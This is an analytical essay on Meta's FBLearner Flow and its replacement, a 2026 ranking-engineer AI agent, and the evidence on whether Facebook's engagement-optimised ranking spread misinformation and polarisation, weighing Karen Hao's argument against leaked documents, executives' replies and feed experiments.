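In June 2024 Flow was still running almost all of Meta's essential recurring training, and more than 1,100 teams used FBLearner, according to @Scale's *Evolution of AI Training Orchestration with Serverless Ecosystem*. But Flow's design had become a problem because it combined machine-learning tools with a general system for running jobs in order, and engineers could not easily change one without the other. The programme for @Scale (2024) also mentions inefficient use of resources and poor tools for finding faults.

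Flow's own overhead affected short jobs most, taking up about a third of the total time for operators that ran for less than five minutes. Flow tracked every workflow in one database, which had grown to about 1.7 terabytes, so Meta had to limit the number of operators in a workflow. A team in Reality Labs, Meta's virtual-reality division, wanted up to 20,000. Engineers also had no convenient way to test a workflow in small pieces because, as in the iris example, Flow had to run their code to discover which steps depended on which.

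Meta kept Flow but replaced its underlying infrastructure. A new general system, Meta Workflow Service, now decides which step should run next, and a separate service starts that step on suitable machines. This let Flow's engineers concentrate on machine learning. Kalro had made a similar point in his talk with TWIML, saying that such platforms should be "modular, not monolithic".

Engineers tested the new system by sending it a copy of every live request. To avoid doing the work twice, they gave it the results of steps the old system had already run. They then compared how each workflow ended and how long it took. Meta completed the move without downtime.

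Meta has since begun to automate experimentation itself. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposes changes to advertising models, launches the training jobs, fixes routine failures and uses the results to choose what to try next. The agent shuts down while a job runs and restarts when the job finishes. It also draws on a database of past experiments, much as engineers could search one another's runs in Flow. Meta does not say whether the agent uses Flow.

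In the agent's first live use, three engineers worked with it to produce proposals for improving eight models. Meta says this would once have taken two engineers per model. It also reports that the agent's changes doubled average accuracy across six models compared with a baseline, but does not say how it measured accuracy. An engineer has to approve the plan and its computing budget before the agent starts work.

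## Whether engagement-optimised models harmed society

Hao argues that FBLearner Flow and the launch test together spread falsehood and extremism on Facebook. Laid out in order, her 2021 argument makes five claims:

1. Flow let teams all over Facebook produce new models quickly.
2. The teams discarded models that cost too much engagement and kept the rest.
3. People engage more with inflammatory posts.
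4. The surviving models therefore showed people more of those posts.
5. Seeing them made people more extreme and societies more divided.

Facebook's usage figures support the claim about Flow, and Gade's account supports the one about launch tests, although a test that tolerates small losses in engagement does not maximise it. Facebook also expected its 2018 change to the feed to reduce the time people spent there. Mark Zuckerberg confirmed that inflammatory posts attract engagement, and leaked documents show that ranking spread some kinds of harmful post, but the effect on society is mostly inferred.

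### Engagement near the limit of the rules

Zuckerberg (2018), in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, drew a simple chart in which engagement rises as a post gets closer to breaking Facebook's rules. He wrote that this happened wherever the company set the limit, even when people said afterwards that they disliked the post. He said the pattern applied to both suggestive photographs just short of nudity and offensive remarks just short of hate speech.

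The chart has no numerical scale, so it doesn't show whether a borderline post gets 10 per cent more engagement or ten times as much. Hao blames the curve on algorithms that reward inflammatory content, while Zuckerberg presented it as a fact about people. Both can be right, because if people comment more on an insulting post, a model that predicts comments will place it higher, where more people will see it and comment.

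Zuckerberg's remedy was to train other models to detect borderline posts and push them down the feed, so that provocation would no longer be rewarded. Hao replies that such a model needs thousands of examples, sometimes millions, before it recognises a new kind of falsehood, and that any post it misses keeps its advantage. Ranking scores were also uncapped, so a few posts stayed on top even after a penalty.

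Facebook defended its detection with figures that do not fully address her criticism. *Social Engagement vs. Social Good*, a summary of the dispute, cites the company's figure that AI flagged about 95 per cent of the hate speech Facebook removed between July and September 2020. This leaves out any hate speech Facebook missed. *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a 2021 Facebook memo to staff, put the prevalence of hate speech at about 0.05 per cent. This is a better measure, but it excludes posts that stay just within the rules, which were the subject of Zuckerberg's chart.

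### What Facebook's researchers found

The best-known internal figure comes from a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook. She found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups on the site, and wrote that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". Most of these joins came through two features, "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) made the presentation public in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*. Other employees told them the problem was not unique to Germany.

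The 64 per cent figure is good evidence that Facebook's software led people to extremist groups. It is weaker evidence that the software favoured those groups, because there is no published figure for ordinary groups. If recommendations also produced 64 per cent of joins to gardening clubs, the tools were promoting groups of every kind. The figure also does not show how many people would have found the extremist groups anyway, or whether their views changed after they joined. It covers only the tools that recommended groups, not the ranking of posts in the feed.

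Facebook would not tell the two reporters what it had done about Lee's findings. A spokeswoman said the company had learned a lot since 2016. Rosen (2020), in *Investments to Fight Polarization*, replied for Facebook that it had stopped recommending groups that repeatedly broke its rules or shared posts that fact-checkers rated false. By late 2021 it had also permanently stopped recommending civic and political groups, according to the staff memo. This suggests that the recommendations had made a difference.

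In 2017 Chris Cox, then chief product officer, backed a task force on polarisation called Common Ground. Its data scientists found that some groups, often built around hobbies, brought together different kinds of people, while others seemed to encourage members to fight or to demonise outsiders. They suggested recommending a wider range of groups and moving arguments into temporary subgroups, so that a dispute about vaccines, for example, wouldn't take over a parenting group. They warned that some of their ideas were "antigrowth". A slide from 2018 read, "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness."

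According to Hao, the task force found that maximising engagement was correlated with polarisation. This is a weaker claim than the one on the slide, and neither she nor the *Wall Street Journal* reporters say how strong the correlation was.

The outcome of a related proposal, "Sparing Sharing", is better documented. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the feed's integrity team, wanted to reduce the influence of the most active accounts. Someone who reacted to 1,500 posts had far more influence on the ranking than someone who reacted to 15, and the most active accounts were also much more partisan than average. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, objected that the change would be unfair to publishers with enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg told the team to go ahead but to cut the weighting by 80 per cent, and signalled that he did not want more proposals of that kind.

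Rosen called these "isolated initiatives" and accused the *Journal* of ignoring dozens of other changes. He cited the fact-checking programme and the 2018 shift towards friends and family, which he presented as a measure against divisive news. Both defences have since weakened. In January 2025 Zuckerberg ended fact-checking in the United States (Hendrix, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*). In the documents Haugen leaked in 2021, Facebook's own staff described the 2018 shift as a cause of divisive content.

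Hao's most direct evidence for an effect on people's opinions comes from a former Facebook AI researcher who joined in 2018. He told her that his team had run "study after study" showing that models which maximise engagement increase polarisation. The team tracked people's positions on various issues and saw them shift as the models supplied more extreme material. This is the right thing to measure, but the researcher is anonymous, and Hao gives no sample, effect size or comparison group. Without a comparison group, the team could not have separated the models' effect from that of an election campaign or of people seeking out more extreme material themselves.

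### What the leaked documents added

The leaked files contain better evidence about ranking. Merrill and Oremus reported in the *Washington Post* that Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many "angry" reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic material. Once the company stopped counting that reaction in its ranking formula, people saw less misinformation and graphic violence but used Facebook as much as before.

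Hagey and Horwitz reported a different effect of the 2018 change. A Polish political party told Facebook that its posts had gone from about half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the new ranking. This is one party's estimate, passed on by Facebook staff, but it suggests that ranking could change politics without persuading readers, by rewarding politicians who attack their opponents.

In its memo, Facebook conceded that the 2018 change made people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. It denied that ranking on one platform could explain the divisions in a whole society, and pointed out that polarising material also circulates on messaging services with no ranking. That is true, but ranking could have made the divisions worse without being their only cause.

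Hao's gravest example is Myanmar, where false stories and hate speech about the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, spread on Facebook before and during mass killings. Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence. This admission was about moderation and leaves open how much ranking spread the posts. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, answered that the company had removed the government's fake accounts, hired Burmese-speaking moderators and built new translation and detection systems. He conceded that it had acted "certainly not quickly enough to prevent some bad things".

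The Next Web's *Facebook AI boss Yann LeCun goes off in Twitter rant* (2021) collected LeCun's other, more combative replies to Hao. He said her article was "full of factual errors" and misdescribed how Facebook ranked posts and what Quiñonero Candela did. He also called rising polarisation "uniquely American" and blamed cable news and talk radio, noting that polarisation had fallen in other countries where people used Facebook just as much.

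The comparison between countries is evidence against Facebook being the main cause of polarisation, but LeCun overstated it. Facebook's *Extremism is bad for our business* (2021) acknowledges that polarisation had risen in several countries, in some before Facebook existed. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Fueling the Fire* makes the more modest claim that social media intensifies American polarisation, which is compatible with a rise that began decades earlier.

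### Experiments on people's feeds

Outside researchers have since tested parts of the argument by changing what people see. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and a large group of academics worked with Meta on experiments around the 2020 US election and published the results in 2023. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking without the company's help. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder posts on X (formerly Twitter) for *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025).

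| Experiment | Sample and length | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, chronological feed | About 23,000 people, three months | Newest posts first, against the usual ranking | Less time on Facebook; uncivil posts down by almost half; posts from untrustworthy sources up by more than two-thirds; no detectable change in polarisation |
| Facebook, no reshares | About 23,000 people, three months | Feed without reshared posts, against the usual feed | Less political news, including from untrustworthy sources; lower knowledge of the news; no detectable change in polarisation |
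| Facebook, fewer like-minded sources | About 23,000 people, three months | Such posts cut by about a third, against the usual feed | Less uncivil language; no detectable change in political attitudes |
| Milli and colleagues | 806 Twitter users, February 2023 | Posts chosen by the ranking, against the newest from accounts they followed | Among political posts, 62 per cent expressed anger against 52, and 46 per cent attacked the other side against 38 |
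| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users, ten days in 2024 | Fewer or more hostile political posts, against an unaltered feed | Feelings towards the other party about two points warmer or colder on a 100-point scale |

The Facebook results are the strongest evidence against Hao's conclusion. Savchuk (2023) notes in *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* that about half of what people saw came from like-minded sources, yet changing the feed did not shift their political attitudes. Switching to a chronological feed reduced uncivil posts but increased content from untrustworthy sources, because ranking had been promoting the former and limiting the latter.

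However, the usual feed was not typical that autumn, because Facebook introduced emergency measures before and after the vote, such as limiting live videos that its systems predicted might concern the election. According to the staff memo, some of these measures stayed in place until February 2021. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the measures cut the misinformation in people's feeds by at least 24 per cent. The experiments therefore compared the altered feeds with one that Facebook had temporarily made safer. Their results still hold for those months, but they may understate the difference between the altered feeds and Facebook's ranking in an ordinary year.

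More fundamentally, changing a few people's feeds could not show whether ranking had changed the society around them. About one in 10,000 of Facebook's American users took part in each experiment. Someone whose feed became chronological still had friends with ranked feeds, and still read newspapers and heard politicians who had spent years learning what Facebook rewarded. If ranking had pushed a party into attacking its opponents more often, people in both groups would have seen the attacks, and comparing the groups would have shown no effect. Three months is also a short time to undo opinions formed over a decade, particularly just before a presidential election. An average over thousands of people can also hide large changes in a few, which matters a great deal if the concern is extremism.

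The experiments measured the effect of changing individual people's feeds for a few months, whereas Hao's claim is about what happened when Facebook changed everyone's feeds for years. These limits do not make a null result evidence of harm.

Milli and colleagues come closest to testing whether ranking by engagement promotes hostility, and they found that it did on Twitter. People also did not prefer the political posts the ranking chose for them, much as Zuckerberg had written of borderline posts. Piccardi and colleagues then showed that such posts can change feelings within days. The two-point change was small, although the researchers compared it to about three years of change in American attitudes. They did not follow people long enough to learn whether the change lasts.

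Neither result necessarily applies to Facebook. People on X mostly follow public figures and strangers, while Facebook's feed has relied more on friends, relatives and groups. Facebook reported that political content made up only 6 per cent of what people saw at the height of the 2020 campaign, so the same ranking bias would affect fewer posts. The companies also rank posts with different formulas, which they change often.

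### Harm to individual users

The courts have mainly considered harm to children. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their services, in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to them as a child. The same week, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law by misleading the public about children's safety.

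Both verdicts concern engagement, since features that bring a child back every day also raise measures such as L6/7. But the Los Angeles case was about one person's compulsive use and the injury it caused her, and it focused on design features such as endless scrolling. Neither jury had to decide whether ranking spreads falsehood or divides voters. People can use an app compulsively without becoming more partisan, or believe a false story on it even if they open it only twice a week.

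According to Hao, an anonymous researcher's team found that people who engaged with melancholy posts could slide into increasingly negative material. The team proposed that the models stop maximising engagement alone for these users. Facebook said it could find no record of the proposal.

### What Quiñonero Candela has said

In 2017, while he still ran AML, Quiñonero Candela told the journalist Steven Levy that Facebook had made the world "a much better place". As an example, he described phoning an acquaintance whose political posts had baffled him, and said he thought he would never have had that conversation without Facebook. He also said that choosing the right mix of posts for a feed was an almost unsolvable problem.

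His tone changed with the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018, when the public learned that a political consultancy had taken the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. He told a conference that month that he had just had his hardest five days at the company and that he would accept criticism. In his later interview with Weights & Biases, he said he hated averages. He complained that most teams used a single figure for all users to decide whether to launch a model, when they should find the group it served worst and ask whether they would still launch it. He was speaking about fairness, but the point applies equally to a launch test that measures total likes and comments.

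Hao last interviewed Quiñonero a month after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. He said that people often unfairly cast AI as "the culprit", and that lies and hate would spread on Facebook with or without it. When she asked whether algorithms had changed the problem at all, he answered, "Honest to God. I don't know."

This answer was evasive about Facebook, whose researchers had by then traced some harmful posts to particular parts of the ranking. But it was a defensible answer about society, and experiments published since have not settled whether engagement-optimised models harmed it.

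He announced that summer that he was leaving. *A Top Facebook AI Researcher Departs After Almost a Decade* (Paul, 2021) quotes him calling the creation of AML "one of the most intense but satisfying things" he had accomplished. In April 2022 he discussed the period on *In Reality*, a Podcast Partners podcast about misinformation. According to the programme's description, he had realised after 2016 and Cambridge Analytica that people could misuse the tools he had helped create. This admits less than Hao was looking for, because she criticises what the models did when they worked as intended.

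### Who answers for the goal

His responsible-AI team focused on whether models treated different groups fairly. Its job did not include changing the recommendation models to limit misinformation or polarisation, which he told Hao was work for other teams. She found no team assigned to do this, while Facebook said it had spread the work across several.

The first argument for holding Quiñonero Candela only slightly responsible is that Flow was a general-purpose tool, which Facebook's engineers used both to predict clicks and to detect hate speech. The feed team chose what to predict, and executives decided how much engagement to give up. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer who commented on Hao's article, blamed incentives that tabloids and talk radio had followed long before Facebook. Quiñonero Candela made a similar distinction when he told Weights & Biases that engineers should raise questions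 about fairness and leave the answers to others, including policy experts and people outside the company.

Quiñonero Candela did more than supply tools. He had run click prediction for advertisements and helped the feed team adopt its methods, and for a couple of years he sat a few steps from Zuckerberg's desk. Faster experiments were bound to help the company pursue whatever goal it had, and he knew what that goal was. His own rule that an engineer's job is to raise questions also counts against him, because he could have asked what a launch test based on engagement failed to measure.

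How much Quiñonero Candela should have foreseen depends on the date. In 2012 he was trying to sell more advertising, and few people were worried about polarisation. By 2016 Lee had written her presentation, though Hao does not say that he saw it. His position changed in April 2018, when Facebook asked him to examine the effects of its algorithms on society. That September, Zuckerberg met him and made bias Quiñonero Candela's priority. Zuckerberg could change the goal, as he showed when he cut Sparing Sharing by 80 per cent. Quiñonero Candela could have argued for a wider remit, but nothing he has said publicly shows that he did.
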